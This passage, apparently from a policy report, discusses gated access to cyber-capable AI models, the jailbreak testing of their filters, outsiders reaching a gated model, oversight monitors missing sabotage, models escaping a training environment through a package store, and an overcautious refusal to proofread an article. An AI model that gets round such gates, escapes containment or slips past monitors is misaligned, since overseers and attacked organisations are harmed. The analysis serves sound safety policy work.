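OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the models respond to the same task at three levels of access. The company asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not help attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also wrote a program to attack a live website, and tested it on the practice server.

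OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. So this access limit, like the one between Fable and Mythos, controls which requests a model will refuse. The published request did not show that the user had permission to attack the website. OpenAI was relying on its earlier vetting, the user's promise to stay within the rules, and monitoring that might detect a breach.

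Vetted users also need logins that resist phishing, and they may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. For users with ordinary trusted access, OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into other people's systems. A purchase does not guarantee approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### Whether vetting works

In describing its programme, neither company says how many applicants it rejects or how often it catches approved users misusing a model. The best published evidence concerns the filters on Fable. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these filters before Fable's release. According to Anthropic, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of hacking abilities, though the company expects someone eventually will.

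The vetting has a weaker record. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview within its first two weeks, with help from a contractor who already had some access. Anthropic's current rules address part of that problem. Under Defense Access, a key to the model expires within seven days, so a stolen or resold key soon stops working. From 15 December, this level will no longer accept long-lived keys. The caps on users also help, although 100 organisations with 75 users each would still give 7,500 people access.

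None of this would reliably catch an insider like Williams at Trenchant, whose intelligence background and senior job would probably have got him through any background check. Monitoring is more likely to catch someone like him, provided somebody outside his team reads the alerts.

### Taking the skill out of general models

Filters leave the skill inside the model, so anyone who stole the weights would get it too. A developer could instead try to remove the skill. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, which raises the question of whether Anthropic weakened the newer model's skill on purpose.

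When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's hacking skill while sparing other abilities. The later ExploitGym results are weak evidence that the experiments worked. Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged a flaw impossible to exploit, and its attempts cost much less than those of Opus 4.6. It may have lost persistence more than knowledge, and a determined user might recover some of the skill by telling it to continue.

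It is also hard to tell what else the model lost. Persistence with a difficult flaw is useful to defenders too, as the working exploit for PHP showed. Measuring the full loss would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the experiments, which only Anthropic could make.

Anthropic's later general models are better at hacking. *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes scores for Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, with its safeguards switched off. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. On a test of rediscovering known flaws, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Anthropic now depends on filters to stop ordinary customers from using that skill.

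Removing dangerous knowledge has worked better in biology. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute left text about dangerous biology out of the training data for small models. This did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tests, and the models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. Programmers seldom need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but anyone who repairs software needs to understand why programs crash and what an outsider could do with a crash, which is most of what an exploit writer knows.

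An overseer with gaps in its knowledge of exploits would be worse at its job. A monitor that can't recognise a deliberate security hole will let it through, and a grader may miss a program that tampers with its own tests. Filters have the practical advantage that a developer can lift them for an overseer or a vetted customer while leaving them on for everyone else. Removing the knowledge would be more useful for models whose weights a developer intends to publish, since the developer can't enforce filters after publication.

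### Defenders on the wrong side of the gate

When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, its staff first sent the attack records to leading commercial models. The model providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

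In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes what he thinks is a dangerous imbalance between attackers, who can use open-weight models with no restrictions or easily removed ones, and people who follow the rules, whose requests are refused. He adds that Fable refused to proofread his article about the incident and passed him to a weaker model. He suspects that restrictions meant to make people safer are making them less safe.

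The companies offer trusted access to address this, but a defender has to apply before the emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and the intruders were active in Hugging Face's systems for about three days. Red Team Access takes two weeks or more. The companies could do better by approving hospitals, software maintainers and hosting services in advance and keeping somebody on call to approve investigators during an attack.

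The Hugging Face case is also unusual because the attackers were OpenAI's own unfiltered models, not a criminal using a downloaded one. Gating is meant to keep such models from criminals, and removing it would make the models available to criminals as well as defenders.

Still, Willison is right that refusals by the leading companies achieve little when a free model will do the same work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit group SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received. Gating closed models therefore protects people only from attacks that the best open models cannot carry out.

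### How much time gating buys

The size of that difference depends on the test. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models using 70 short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability instead.

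| Comparison | Test | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking skill | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

A lag of six to seven months does not reliably predict when an open model would match the skill of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. That lag would imply a match by early November, but AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

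Open models can already do some dangerous work of the same kind. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published in their source code but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and each exploit worked after a single click by the victim. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits came from a different test, so the two results don't show that the models are equally good. But a criminal with a modest budget could now attack people in the days before their browser updates.

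AISI replies to the objection about time that the lag gives defenders a chance to prepare. A few months can be enough to repair a program, as they were for PHP's maintainers, but getting everyone to install the repair is harder. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) is fairly hopeful about the strain on security teams after October's wave of serious flaws, which he says "seems like the system working".

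The delay also repeats with each generation of models. If a company restricts every new model to vetted defenders for half a year, they always have a better tool than criminals do and can search new software for flaws before it ships. This gives a lasting advantage to organisations that keep their software up to date. Those running old, unpatched programs gain almost nothing, because open models will eventually find the same flaws.

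### Reviewing attacker models before training

A stricter measure would be to review plans to train an attacking model before training starts, as the US government has done with some research on viruses. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 the government stopped funding several kinds of similar experiments. Under a 2017 framework, a panel at the US health department had to review proposed experiments that might make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous before the department would fund them. The panel asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could contain the virus.

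Those questions suit a project like GPT-Red. OpenAI knew in advance that it was building an attacker, the training run was very large, and stolen weights, like an escaped virus, could not be recalled. A reviewer could have asked whether GPT-5.5 with good tools would find enough of the same flaws. The reviewer could also have checked that the training environment was sealed. That check might have led OpenAI to examine more closely the package store through which other models escaped that summer.

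The comparison with virology fails for models like Mythos Preview. A virologist can name the virus and the planned change before the experiment begins, but Anthropic says it never set out to train a model to hack. To catch such a model, a panel would have to review every large training run, and nobody could reliably predict how much hacking skill a run would produce. Testing a finished model before release is more practical. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access for that purpose when a model advances abilities that matter to national security. However, testing at that stage comes too late to prevent someone from stealing the model during training.

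Small attackers would escape review as well. A flu experiment needs samples, a secure laboratory and trained staff, but *ANCHOR* needed only a downloadable model and a little training. A threshold based on computing power would exempt such work and apply mainly to the few companies that can train something like GPT-Red. The 2017 framework had a similar gap, because it covered only research the health department funded. AI companies mostly spend their own money, so reviewing their training would require a law.

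Delay also does more harm in computer security than in flu research. When a panel holds up a flu experiment, there is usually no adversary racing to find the same mutation. Criminals and foreign governments are always looking for new attacks, and a developer that can't train an attacker has to release less well-tested products. A review would therefore need a short deadline, perhaps a few weeks. It would also have to cover what happens after training, including who may use the attacker, where its weights are stored and whether the developer could delete it once it has trained a safer overseer.
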